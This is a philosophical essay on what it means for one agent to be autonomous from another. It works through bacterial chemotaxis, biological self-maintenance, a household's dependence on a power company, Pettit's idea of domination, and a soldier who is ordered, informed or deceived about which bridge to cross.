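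*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, occasionally tumbling and setting off in a random direction. While the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, point out that the bacterium has no access to its own position. It registers only one quantity going up and down as it swims.

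A simplified version on a straight line shows why this works. Suppose that the bacterium swims at speed v, that each tumble is equally likely to point it either way, and that its runs last on average t₁ seconds up the gradient and t₂ seconds down it. Its average speed up the gradient is then

v × (t₁ − t₂) / (t₁ + t₂).

If runs toward the sugar last three seconds and runs away from it last one second, the bacterium moves toward the sugar at half its swimming speed. If the sugar is evenly spread, runs in both directions last equally long and the bacterium gets nowhere on average. Moving the sugar to the other end of the line reverses the bacterium's direction of travel.

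The bacterium's tumbling therefore varies with the sugar, so on the variation reading the bacterium is not autonomous from the gradient. The decision repair doesn't help, because the gradient affects how the bacterium pursues its food. With that repair alone, the bacterium would be autonomous from the sugar it has eaten but not from the sugar it is swimming towards.

It is odd that a bacterium would gain autonomy from the food gradient by ignoring it, since it would then be more likely to starve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* makes the general point that everything we do is a response to circumstances beyond our control, and that only some influences undermine our authority over our actions. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *autonomous* similarly describes an autonomous system as independent of external control, though not necessarily unaffected by external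 systems.

The result is worse under the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, which counts their mouse as an agent because it adapts to the ice and the cheese. If ice and cheese could be Y, that adaptation would stop the mouse from being autonomous from them.

But capable agents respond to other agents too. A driver slows down for a cyclist, and a chess player responds to her opponent's moves. If responding to sugar doesn't make a bacterium less autonomous, it isn't obvious why responding to another agent would make an agent less autonomous.

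Suppose a biologist wants a bacterium in the left-hand corner of a dish and releases sugar there from a pipette. In a second dish, sugar leaks at the same rate from a scrap of fruit in the same corner. The two bacteria receive the same sugar and swim in the same way. Now suppose both bacteria are mutants that swim away from sugar. The fruit still leaks in the left-hand corner, so the mutant in that dish leaves that corner. The biologist still wants her bacterium on the left, so she moves her pipette to the right, and her mutant swims left.

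The biologist passes the causal test, unlike the fruit, because she would do something else if her sugar had a different effect. Where her bacterium ends up therefore depends on what she wants, while nobody's wants affect where the bacterium in the other dish ends up. This is the main reason for requiring Y to be an agent. When Y has goals and can adjust its input to suit them, X's decisions can come to serve Y's goals, and a relation meant to describe who is directing whom should reflect that.

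The requirement that both parties be agents only excludes cases where there is no agent to do the directing. It doesn't settle which effects of one agent on another count as input, because the cyclist and the chess opponent are agents but may not be directing anyone on a given occasion.

Narrowing "input to a decision" to orders, requests and the like does not remove the requirement that the other party be an agent. The bacterium would be autonomous from a food gradient because a gradient gives no orders, but only agents give orders, so the narrower definition still depends on the requirement. The bacterium would also count as autonomous from the biologist, even though she moves it wherever she likes, because she does so without giving it orders.

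### Whether a thing can be Y at all

If Y has to be an agent, "the bacterium is autonomous from sugar" needs some interpretation. Let I(Y, X, g) mean that Y contributes to X's decisions about g. We have three options for what to say when Y is a thing like sugar.

- Undefined: A(X, Y, g) is true or false only when Y is an agent, and is then true if I(Y, X, g) is false.
- Trivially true: A(X, Y, g) means "if Y is an agent, then I(Y, X, g) is false".
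- False: A(X, Y, g) means "Y is an agent, and I(Y, X, g) is false".

Treating the statement as false brings back the food objection. The bacterium would fail to be autonomous from sugar simply because sugar isn't an agent. That leaves the other two options.

If the relation is undefined when one party isn't an agent, the question of whether a bacterium is autonomous from sugar has no answer. The drawback is that we must decide whether the other party is an agent before we can say whether something is autonomous from it. Take a cat that sleeps wherever the heating is on. The sentence "the cat isn't autonomous from the thermostat in choosing where to sleep" is true if the thermostat is an agent, and neither true nor false if it isn't. Two people who disagree about whether thermostats are agents would then also disagree about whether that sentence has a truth value. Researchers who want to measure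 a system's autonomy from its environment would also need a separate relation for it.

If an agent is trivially autonomous from anything that is not an agent, every such sentence is either true or false, but some of the true ones are misleading. A moth that circles a candle until it burns would be autonomous from the flame. A gambler would be autonomous from the slot machine, though perhaps not from the casino. Counting the things an agent is autonomous from would also be misleading. A prisoner who does whatever his one guard says, in a cell built of 999 bricks, would be autonomous from 999 of the 1,000 things around him.

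The choice doesn't affect claims about being autonomous from everyone, because "for every Y, if Y is an agent, then Y contributes nothing" is true in exactly the same situations as "no agent contributes anything". The options differ only for sentences that name a particular thing, and for those "undefined" seems better. It causes difficulties with borderline agents, which are hard to classify anyway, whereas the trivial option has strange results even for things that are clearly not agents, such as candles.

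### How a cell keeps itself going

Some theoretical biologists and philosophers use "autonomy" to mean a property that an organism has partly because it needs food. Their theory grew out of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's work in the 1970s, and its central idea is organizational closure. In an organizationally closed system, each process keeps at least one other going and would run down if isolated from the rest.

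Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It has three reactions, in which F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule of the cell's membrane:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

One molecule of A becomes B and gives off waste. B becomes C and gives off a piece of membrane, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A. Adding the three reactions gives A + F → 2A + M + W, and cancelling one A from each side leaves

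F → A + M + W.

The protocell makes all its own parts, since A comes from C, C from B and B from A, and the membrane that holds them together comes from B. But all the material for new parts comes from the food, F. Closure therefore means that the processes depend on one another, not that the cell is sealed off. If F runs out, the remaining A and B turn into C and the reactions stop. Nothing replaces the membrane molecules as they decay, and eventually the cell falls apart. The membrane also has to let food in at a suitable rate, because too much would burst the cell and too little would let the reactions run down.

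Every living thing needs this exchange for physical reasons. Barandiaran contrasts two kinds of order. Chemical bonds hold a crystal together, and it keeps its shape indefinitely if left alone. A hurricane exists only while energy flows through it, as do the rolling patterns that form in a liquid heated from below. A cell has the second kind of order. Its parts decay, and by the second law of thermodynamics an isolated system tends towards disorder, so a cell has to keep taking in matter and energy to rebuild itself.

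Unlike a hurricane, a cell can also control its exchanges with its surroundings. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) compare a cell with a candle flame, which recovers from a small puff of air but merely reacts to it. A cell uses energy to pump ions across its membrane against their concentration gradient, which prevents an osmotic crisis. The paper calls processes that control such exchanges interactive, and those that produce the cell constitutive. The two kinds depend on each other, because the pumps keep the cell intact and the cell makes the pumps.

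This theory strongly supports the claim that needing food doesn't reduce autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues define an autonomous system as an open one, meaning that it depends on conditions that themselves depend on its environment. A crystal doesn't qualify because it needs nothing. They also reject the idea that more autonomy means fewer needs. Barandiaran borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's phrase "needful freedom" and writes that the freer an agent becomes, the more it depends on particular materials and environments. For example, a bacterium that can swim reaches sugar that a drifting one would miss, but it also has to power its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it.

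### When a cell acts

Agency requires more than organizational closure. The original conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues, which Abel and colleagues adopted, are individuality (the system marks itself off from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (the system is the active source of the interaction) and normativity (the interaction can succeed or fail by the system's own norm).

They test these conditions on several cases. A gas in a container fails the first, because the container sets its limits. A cell that water enters by passive osmosis fails the second, even if the water benefits it. A kitten warmed by its mother also fails the second, because the mother does the warming. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease fail the third, since they come from her own body but aren't governed by any norm. A bacterium that swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism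 meets all three.

On this account, whether something is an agent depends on the interaction, much as A(X, Y, g) depends on the goal. The kitten can be the agent of its pouncing even though it isn't the agent of its own warming.

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to pin down. One might say that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, because for most of the way down there is little physical difference between someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other:

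- dS/dt = φ(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = ψ(S, E; Q)
- Δp = h(S), where p belongs to Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical, with the system and the environment each affecting the other. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions over a limited time. For example, the diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and after that gravity pulls her down.

The same structure fits the bacterium and the sugar gradient. Sugar changes the bacterium's state, and the bacterium changes the sugar by eating it. But only the bacterium adjusts the interaction, by changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, and it does this in a way that keeps it alive. Along with the comparison with the biologist, this is a reason to deny that the gradient directs the bacterium.

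The condition about metabolism matters for the causal test. A bacterium with a fixed rule for swimming towards anything that binds to its sugar sensors would be like the thermostat wired to a cooler, because it would keep swimming up a gradient of an imitation sugar that didn't feed it. If its swimming depended on what its metabolism got from the sugar, it would stop swimming up the gradient once the sugar no longer fed it, and so would pass the test on its own.

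Not everyone accepts that bacteria are agents. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, the philosopher James DiFrisco argues that agency is a psychological concept drawn from talk about people's beliefs, intentions and deliberation. In his view, saying that an organism decides something is just shorthand for describing a mechanism. He and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program" in 2025. The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that she and her colleagues use the term for organisms' physical capacity to regulate themselves in response to conditions, without conscious desire or intention. She says the existence of this capacity is a testable hypothesis.

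If DiFrisco is right, the bacterium can't be X, and the short definition doesn't apply to it. But the food objection still holds, because the queen needs bread. The example of the biologist's dish would also need a different subject, such as a child whom the biologist leads round a garden with a trail of sweets.

### Where the biologists mean something else

The biological theory supports the claim that a bacterium can depend on food and still be autonomous, but it doesn't support limiting the definition of autonomy to independence from other agents. Barandiaran and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the system that affects it and is affected by it. This can include other organisms, so leaking fruit and a biologist with a pipette both count as environment. The bacteria in the two dishes are equally autonomous in this sense because they maintain themselves in the same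 way, even though one is going where somebody wants it to go.

Biological autonomy is a property of a single system, which has it if it produces and maintains itself. A system can therefore have biological autonomy without autonomy from someone, or the reverse. The biologist's bacterium is biologically autonomous but not autonomous from her. A robot that sorts parcels by a method nobody interferes with may be autonomous from its operator in sorting them, although it doesn't produce or repair any of its own parts. Barandiaran and colleagues can also define an agent as a kind of autonomous organization without making the short definition circular, because by "autonomous" they mean self-maintaining, which doesn't imply freedom from anyone's direction.

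The two senses come closest when one living system becomes part of another. Moreno and colleagues argue that when cells combine into a multicellular organism, they keep their metabolic autonomy but their interactive processes become heavily constrained. A liver cell and a free-living amoeba both need food, so that need can't explain why the liver cell seems less autonomous. It seems less autonomous because something else regulates more of what it does.

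Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, name the two broad approaches. *Behavioural* autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its environment, whether or not a designer determined what the system is. *Constitutive* autonomy concerns whether the system produces its own identity, as a cell does. Strictly speaking, a system either has constitutive autonomy or lacks it, while behavioural autonomy comes in degrees. Froese and colleagues propose treating both as dimensions of a single concept, and discuss how even the constitutive dimension might come in degrees.

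The constitutive approach excludes all current robots, because a robot's continued existence as a unit doesn't depend on its own operation, but future robots might qualify. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions for agency don't include being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that networks of habits or of movements and sensations might sustain themselves as metabolism does. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, had already defined a behavioural kind of autonomy based on the biological kind. A system has it if it adjusts its own behaviour to keep certain essential variables within survivable limits, through a process partly separate from its metabolism.

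The short definition is behavioural, since it doesn't depend on how X came to exist or what keeps it in existence. But some behavioural definitions conflict with the food objection. Froese and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called robots autonomous if they had no tether and carried all their energy and computing power on board. By that standard, an outside source of energy counts against a robot's autonomy. Carrying an energy supply is different from deciding without direction, though. A robot may select every turn it makes even if it runs on a mains cable, and a radio-controlled toy car doesn't select any of its turns even with a full battery.

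Froese and colleagues object more generally that behavioural definitions risk making the concept of autonomy meaningless, because requirements such as functioning without human intervention, supervision or instruction are "almost trivially fulfilled" by many artificial agents and by all organisms. The short definition is less vulnerable to this objection because it names Y. A bacterium in a pond is trivially autonomous from every human being, but the bacterium in the biologist's dish is autonomous from her colleague at the next bench and not from her.

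## A household and its electricity supplier: dependence on another agent

Sugar can't be Y, because it isn't an agent, but an electricity company can. It has goals, employs people to pursue them, and could tell its customers what to do. So if needing the company's electricity doesn't make a household less autonomous from it, the reason can't be that the company isn't an agent. The reason must be that electricity, like the sugar a bacterium has already eaten, contributes nothing to any decision.

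Many researchers would say the household's need does reduce its autonomy. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, found 50 papers that placed individual independence at the centre of autonomy or agency, and 54 that emphasised how people's social surroundings support them.

### The capability footprint

*Towards a measure of Autonomy and what it means for EA* (WillPearson, 2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea of autonomy as doing things by yourself to everyday activities. Most people can open a door autonomously. They can also flick a light switch by themselves, but the light comes on only because other people run an electricity grid, so nobody connected to the grid can turn on a light autonomously.

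The "capability footprint" of an activity is roughly the volume of physical space it requires. For turning on a light, it includes the wiring in the house, the grid, the power stations, the people who maintain them and the miners who dig up the fuel. An activity isn't autonomous if its footprint contains other agents or things that other agents maintain. The footprint of navigating by compass includes the Earth's molten core, but no agent maintains the core, so the navigator is autonomous. A navigator who uses GPS isn't autonomous, because she relies on satellites whose operators could stop maintaining them.

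WillPearson allows an exception for suppliers who are easy to replace, on the grounds that people lose autonomy only when other agents "can decide to stop you performing an action". We need plants to breathe, but they are unlikely to all stop making oxygen, so we breathe autonomously. An idealised free market is similar, because if one company stops selling a product, another will fill the gap. But real markets have natural monopolies, patents and regulations, so the essay assumes that an autonomous activity can't involve any other humans.

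The exception suggests that what matters is who can stop whom, and volume is a poor guide to that. Suppose a tenant gets her electricity from a water wheel behind the house, which her landlord runs. The footprint of her lighting is a few hundred metres across, far smaller than that of a household on a national grid. But her landlord can cut off her power whenever he likes, while a miner a thousand kilometres away who helps supply the grid can't cut off a particular household. WillPearson's proposed score, the number of important activities a person can perform divided by the volume they require, has the same fault. If the tenant moves to a house on the grid and can do the same things, her score falls, although nobody can now cut her off on a whim.

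The short definition implies that an ordinary household is autonomous from its electricity supplier when it lights its kitchen. The household decides whether and when to turn on the light, and what to use it for. As WillPearson points out, the people who run the grid know nothing about the switch beyond a tiny blip in energy use, so they can hardly be steering the household's decision.

### Dependence as a loss of autonomy

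Castelfranchi and Falcone have a more developed theory on which the household is not autonomous. Sanchis contrasts two families of theories, one based on power relationships between agents, in which he puts Castelfranchi's, and one based on an agent's choices, in which he puts Barber's. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, set out the main terms of the first kind of theory:

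- A *goal* is a state of the world that an agent wants to be true.
- A *resource* is a tool, capacity or material reserve available to an agent.
- An agent has the *power* to achieve a goal if it has the abilities and resources to do so, in a given context and at a given time, with a high enough probability of success.
- One agent *depends* on another for a goal if achieving it takes actions, plans or resources that the second agent has and the first lacks.

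The household's goal is to light its kitchen. The resource it needs is electricity, and it cannot light the kitchen without the company's help, so it depends on the company whether or not it realises this. Falcone and Castelfranchi also count an agent as dependent when its own resources are merely less convenient to use, so a household with candles may still depend on the company for light.

On this theory, the household is therefore not autonomous from the company in lighting its kitchen. Enoiu and Frasheri (2018) point out in *Test Agents* that this can change with circumstances. A household with solar panels and no battery is autonomous from the company in lighting its cellar at noon, but not at midnight.

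The theory distinguishes needing a thing from needing someone to do something. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post summarising work by Conte and Castelfranchi, calls these resource dependence and social dependence. A bacterium's dependence on sugar is only resource dependence. The household depends on electricity as a resource, but it also depends socially on the company, because someone has to keep the current flowing. So the theory can count the bacterium, but not the household, as autonomous from other agents.

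In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) applies the theory to an imaginary laboratory. An expert in telecommunications can write a paper on the subject and typeset it, so he is autonomous for that goal. A colleague can write a paper on multi-agent systems but can't use the typesetting language LaTeX, so he depends on someone else for that goal. Under the short definition, both may be autonomous, since whoever typesets the colleague's paper, like the violinist's luthier, needn't have any say in the work.

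The two theories could be measuring different things. Enoiu and Frasheri divide an agent's autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the ability to decide on one's own goals. The household lacks self-sufficiency in lighting but has self-directedness. Castelfranchi seems to value self-directedness more, since his slides describe having one's own goals as the "complete/deep/true" form of autonomy. He also notes that every action relies on some outside process or agent, so an agent that depended on nothing could hardly exist.

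Sichman classifies an agent that needs help as dependent rather than autonomous, but also says that other agents enhance its autonomy when their skills complement its own. Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise say that belonging to a group can increase an agent's autonomy by giving it powers and resources. These claims are consistent if what increases is the range of goals the agent can achieve. The grid lets the household read, cook and wash clothes after dark, whether or not it leaves the household free to choose among them.

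However, there is a better argument against leaving dependence out. In *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992) argue that one agent's dependence on another predicts the second agent's power to influence the first. Sichman calls dependence and social power duals because an agent gains power over one that depends on it. In social psychology, interdependence theory similarly holds that one party has power over another that needs things from it and can't get them elsewhere (summarised in Pratto, 2020).

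Suppose an electricity company has never contacted either of two neighbours. One has her own generator, and the other gets all her power from the company. On the receipt reading, both are equally autonomous from the company, since neither has received any input from it. But the second is autonomous only as long as the company leaves her alone. The receipt reading treats the two alike until the company makes a threat, so it seems to leave out the dependence that makes the threat possible.

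### How dependence can turn into input

Suppose a household values a month's electricity at 10 and attending a protest at 4, and cares about nothing else. Normally it can have both, for a total of 14, while staying at home gives it only the electricity, so it goes to the protest. Then its only supplier announces that it will cut off electricity for a month to anyone who attends. Attending is now worth 4 and staying at home is still worth 10, so the household stays at home.

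The household needed electricity just as much before the announcement as after it. What changed its decision was the threat, so the threat is input and the need isn't. But the need determines how much the threat can do. Let p be the probability that the company carries out the threat, and let b be the value of whatever the household would use instead of the company's electricity. Attending is then worth 4 + 10(1 − p) + pb, and staying at home is worth 10. The household attends if

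4 > p(10 − b).

With no substitute, b is 0, and the threat works if the household thinks it more than 40% likely that the company will carry it out. If solar panels could provide electricity worth 7, the household would lose at most 3 by attending, so the threat would fail even if the household were certain the company would carry it out. If a rival company could take over at once for a slightly higher price, b might be 9, and the first company could deter the household only from things worth less than 1 to it.

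A household depends less on a supplier it can replace. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it OR-dependence when an agent can reach its goal with help from any one of several others, and AND-dependence when it needs all of them. A household with a choice of companies is OR-dependent on them, and can ignore a threat from one. But if all the companies use the same wires, the household also depends on the owner of the wires, and having a choice of companies doesn't help if that owner makes the threat.

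The quantity 10 − b can also rise without anyone giving the household input about the protest. If the company quietly buys its only rival, b might fall from 9 to 0. The household still goes to the protest, but the company could now deter it from anything worth less than 10, rather than only things worth less than 1. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways to make others more dependent, including taking away their resources, giving them new goals that they can't achieve alone, and making competitors look less capable. A company that persuades a household to replace its wood stove with electric heating does something like giving it a new goal that it can't achieve alone. The company gives input about how to heat the house and, as a side effect, gains power over many of the household's other decisions.

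The company also needs the household's payments. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this reciprocal dependence, where each side needs the other for a different goal, and use it to estimate an agent's potential for negotiation. Leaving aside differences in ability, each possible partner who needs something from the agent adds 1/(1 + n) to that potential, where n is the number of others competing for the partner's help. A household that shares a single supplier with 99,999 others therefore has a potential of 1/100,000. The formula assumes that competing requests make a partner less available, which is truer of a busy plumber than of a power station, but it shows how unequal the two sides are. The company would hardly notice losing one customer, so its threat is easy to believe. If all 100,000 households went to the protest, cutting them off would leave the company with no customers, and p would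 probably be much lower.

A threat like this can keep the household at home, but it can't make the household believe that the protesters are wrong. Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that nobody can change another agent's beliefs by threats or promises. He also listed conditions that guarantee an agent's control over its goals, one of which is that it adopts another agent's goal only when doing so serves its own interests. The threatened household meets this condition, because it stays at home purely to keep its electricity. Acting out of self-interest is therefore not enough to make it autonomous from the company.

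### The same payoffs from a generator

Now suppose there is no electricity company. A woman who lives alone runs a generator that provides electricity worth 10 a month. On the day of the protest, the generator needs constant tending. If she goes out that day, it will break down and take a month to repair. The payoffs are the same as under the threat.

| | Stay at home | Go to the protest | Choice |
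|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 14 | goes |
| Company's threat | 10 | 4 | stays |
| Generator that needs tending | 10 | 4 | stays |

Under the short definition, the threatened household isn't autonomous from the company in deciding how to spend the day. The woman with the generator may be autonomous from everyone, because nobody has contributed to her decision. The definition may seem to give too much weight to a difference that isn't reflected in the payoffs. Both stay at home for the electricity, and it may not console the woman that only a machine constrains her.

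Joseph Raz's account of autonomy helps explain how the two cases are alike and how they differ. A comment under WillPearson's essay quotes the philosopher John Danaher's summary of the account: an autonomous person must be able to plan for her goals, have an adequate range of options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. The woman and the threatened household have lost the same option, so they meet the second condition equally well. Only the household fails the third condition, independence. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz treats independence as partly a matter of how people should relate to each other, and says that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's. A generator cannot do this because it has no will.

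The difference also shows when someone tries to get around the constraint. The generator needs tending whatever anyone thinks of the protest, so if the woman pays a neighbour to watch it, it keeps running and she can go. If the household sends a cousin to the protest in its place, or sends money, the company can extend its threat to cousins or donors. Like the biologist who moves her pipette when her bacterium swims the wrong way, the company can adjust what it does until it gets the result it wants.

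Some political theorists define power in a way that draws a similar line. Dowding's definition, quoted in *power and luck* (2012), is that social power is the ability to deliberately change another actor's incentives in order to bring about outcomes. The company deliberately changes the woman's incentives, unlike the generator. Rainer Forst's definition is broader. According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, he holds that A exercises power over B by affecting the reasons on which B acts, whether through good arguments, manipulation or coercion. The woman also has a reason to stay at home because of the generator, but no agent gave her that reason.

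The company can constrain the woman through a machine as well as through a threat. Suppose it built the generator, and chose a design that needs tending on protest days because it wanted its customers to stay at home. She would have the same machine and the same payoffs, but the company would have contributed to her decision just as it did by threatening the household, even if she never found out.

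Cases where an agent causes the constraint without caring about the decision are harder. Suppose an engineer from the company has to replace a faulty meter on the day of the protest, and someone must let him in or the electricity will go off for a month. The payoffs are the same again, but now an agent is behind them. The company picked the date from a list and would have accepted any other, so in Dowding's terms it hasn't exercised social power over whether the household protests. Taken literally, though, "whatever Y contributes to X's decisions" includes the appointment, and would also include an accidental power cut that leads the household to decide to light candles.

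Barber and Martin would probably treat the power cut, like the rabbit's dodging, as a change to the environment. If the short definition is about who directs whom, it should do the same, and count a change in someone's circumstances as input only if another agent makes it to affect their decision. An accidental power cut would therefore not be input, but a high evening tariff would be if the company set it to make people do their washing at night. The household would then be less autonomous from the company in deciding when to do its washing, although it might welcome the cheaper rate at midnight.

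### Power that nobody uses

In *Émile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. He argues that dependence on things does not harm freedom, and that all vices come from dependence on people, which corrupts master and slave alike. He would therefore distinguish depending on the generator from depending on the company, even before the company made any threats.

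Philip Pettit develops a similar thought in *Republicanism* (1997), where he understands freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. The slave of a kindly master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By the same reasoning, a household is unfree in relation to a monopoly that may cut off anyone for any reason, even if it never has.

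Power of this kind can affect decisions without anyone using it. Suppose the company has said nothing about the protest, but the household thinks there is a 50% chance that it will cut off those who attend. Attending is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and staying at home is worth 10, so the household stays at home, even if the company has no such plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this by distinguishing objective dependence from the dependence an agent believes in, and argue that believed dependence guides what agents do.

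On the receipt reading, the frightened household is autonomous from the company, which is hard to accept. On the variation reading it isn't, because the household would go to the protest if the company credibly promised not to cut anyone off. The household's lack of autonomy doesn't imply that the company has done anything wrong.

The case is less clear when the household isn't afraid of its monopoly supplier and the company has no interest in protests. If we count only the threats the company is likely to make, there are none, and the household is autonomous. Pettit would object that the household's independence then rests on the company's goodwill. If we instead count every threat the company is able to make, we also have to count a neighbour's ability to threaten to burn the house down, which doesn't ordinarily mean that he directs what goes on inside it.

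Pettit's word "arbitrary" suggests counting only threats that Y could carry out without having to answer to anyone. The police and the courts make the neighbour answerable, and they would do the same to the company if the law required it to supply everyone who paid their bills. Rousseau thought that if laws could be as inflexible as the laws of nature, dependence on people would become like dependence on things. A household whose supplier can't legally refuse it would then be in much the same position as the woman with the generator.

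On this wider version of the variation reading, the short definition can distinguish between the two neighbours. A threat to cut off power could change the decisions of the neighbour who relies on the company, but not those of the neighbour with her own generator. The wider version also doesn't count a household as autonomous merely because it happens to want what the company wants. Suppose attending the protest is worth −1 to a household. A threat to cut off protesters makes no difference, since the household was staying at home anyway. But the company could instead threaten to cut off everyone who stayed away. Going would then be worth 10 − 1 = 9 and staying at home 0, so the household would go.

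A household that values the protest at 12 attends even if it is sure to lose its electricity, because 12 is more than 10. No threat to cut it off can change its decision, so it is autonomous from the company with respect to the protest, even on the wider version. Pettit would still say that the company dominates the household, since it can impose a heavy loss on the household for attending. The short definition doesn't cover this because it concerns only what the household decides, not what it loses as a result.

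The wider version also has a drawback. Suppose a company that answers to nobody could make a household repaint its front door by threatening to cut off its electricity. On the wider version, the household isn't autonomous from the company in choosing the door's colour, even if nobody at the company has ever thought about the door. Castelfranchi and Falcone might welcome that result, since it makes dependence on an unaccountable supplier a loss of autonomy in almost everything. But it departs from what people ordinarily mean when they say that someone acts without another's input. It would be clearer to say that the household chooses the colour without the company's input, but that the company could make it choose differently.

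Ferreira draws a similar line in terms of authority. On that view, being able to shut a system down doesn't by itself give anyone a mandate over what the system does. Likewise, the company's control of the current gives it no authority over whether the household goes out. But a threat doesn't create a mandate either, so a household that stays at home for fear of being cut off would presumably still be autonomous by Ferreira's test. The short definition is stricter because under it the threat counts as input, whether or not the company had any right to make it.

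## A soldier ordered, advised or deceived: what counts as input

A supplier's threat works by changing what a household stands to lose. Agents can also affect each other's decisions in other ways, most of which armies use.

Suppose a soldier wants to cross a river that has two bridges. The south bridge is nearer, so he will use it if nobody interferes. In each of four versions of the story, somebody does:

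- His commander orders him to use the north bridge.
- A scout reports, truthfully, that the south bridge has collapsed.
- An enemy plants a report that the south bridge has collapsed. It is still standing, but there is an ambush at the north bridge.
- An engineer blows up the south bridge to stop some tanks, and the soldier finds the wreckage when he gets there.

The soldier ends up at the north bridge every time, so his route alone doesn't show whether anyone directed him.

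### Three kinds of intervention

Barber and Martin sort interventions by what they mainly affect. One agent can change another's environment, influence its beliefs by giving it information, or help determine which goals and tasks it pursues.

| | What changes first | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order | the soldier's task | goal or task determination |
| Scout's report | his beliefs, for the better | belief influence |
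| Enemy's report | his beliefs, for the worse | belief influence |
| Engineer's explosion | the river crossing | environmental modification |

Under their definition, only the order reduces the soldier's autonomy. They call freedom from goal and task determination the "primary dimension" of autonomy, partly because a commander or an employer has the authority to assign a task without convincing anyone that it needs doing. A scout, who lacks that authority, gives the soldier a fact, and he still has to work out what to do, such as going north, looking for a boat or waiting for repairs.

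Barber and Martin say they are defining one dimension of autonomy, control over decision-making, and "primary" doesn't mean "only", so their definition leaves open whether a lie reduces autonomy in some other way.

An interaction can also fit more than one of the table's categories. The commander's order gives the soldier a new task, but it also gives him the belief that she wants him at the north bridge and changes his environment, at least by making a sound. Barber and Martin suggest that designers classify each interaction by its most important effect, which for an order is the new task. But they admit that it can be hard to trace a change inside an agent to a particular intervention, since the agent's goals, beliefs and environment all affect one another. It is even harder for someone who doesn't know how the agent works inside.

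Suppose the commander says only, "The south bridge is down." The soldier goes north whether he takes this as information or as a polite order. We could find out which by letting him discover that the south bridge is still standing. He will turn back and use it if he took her words as information, but carry on north if he took them as an order. An observer who can't run this experiment has to know how the soldier makes decisions. Barber and Martin likewise expect that a method for classifying interactions may have to rely on knowledge of each agent's internal design.

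Orders also depend on beliefs more than the phrase "simply assign" suggests. In his 2011 slides, Castelfranchi says that X adopts Y's goal p when X comes to have p as a goal just because X believes that Y has it. In slightly adapted notation, X then has the goal

R-Goal(X, p, Bel(X, Goal(Y, p))),

which means that X has the goal p for as long as X believes that p is Y's goal. The soldier heads north because he believes that his commander wants him to, and if he hears that she has changed her mind, he drops the goal. He also needs some motive for doing what she wants, such as loyalty or fear of a court martial, and he could refuse. This is compatible with Barber and Martin's point about authority. The commander doesn't have to convince him that the north bridge is better, but she does have to convince him that she wants him to use it.

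### The deceived soldier

Nobody orders the deceived soldier to do anything. He considers both bridges, concludes from the enemy's false report that only the north one will get him across, and chooses it himself. Under Barber and Martin's definition, he therefore has as much autonomy as the soldier who heard the truth. Yet he goes where the enemy wants him. If the ambush had been at the south bridge, the enemy would have reported that the north bridge was down, and he would have gone south.

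The receipt and variation readings don't distinguish between the two soldiers either. Each received a report and would have decided differently without it. We can use either reading to deny that the deceived soldier is autonomous from the enemy, but then we must also deny that the informed soldier is autonomous from the scout.

The electricity company's evening tariff counted as input because the company set it to affect when people did their washing. We could extend this to beliefs, and count a report as input if the speaker intends it to affect the decision. That would include the enemy's report but, unfortunately, also the scout's, because she reports the collapse so that the soldier won't waste a trip to the south bridge.

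An honest scout's report depends on the state of the bridges, while the enemy's depends on which bridge the enemy wants the soldier to use, the one with the ambush. If both speakers changed their minds about which bridge they wanted the soldier to use, and the bridges stayed the same, only the enemy's report would change. Since the soldier's choice follows the report, it depends on what the enemy wants but not on what the scout wants. The biologist who moved her pipette differed from the leaking fruit in the same way.

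We can therefore count influence on beliefs as input only to the extent that what the speaker conveys, whether or not it is true, depends on which decision she wants. A scout who misreads her map and wrongly reports a collapse sends the soldier the wrong way, but she isn't directing him, because she would have made the same mistake whatever she wanted. A guide paid by an innkeeper near the north bridge does direct him if she truthfully mentions the sniper near the south bridge but leaves out the two near the north one. Few real speakers fit either case exactly. A scout who would like company on the road north may slightly exaggerate the cracks in the south bridge, which gives the soldier a little input.

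Someone might reply that the enemy wrongs the soldier without making him any less autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy supports this with the example of Othello. When he kills Desdemona, he aims to do what he has good reason to do and fails, but he is still the author of his misguided actions. The example fits the soldier closely because Shakespeare's Othello is mistaken as a result of Iago's deception. According to the entry, philosophers who identify autonomy with responsiveness to one's own reasoning also allow that an autonomous person can have all sorts of false beliefs. They would object if somebody directly manipulated the person's reasoning, but the enemy only gave the soldier a false premise.

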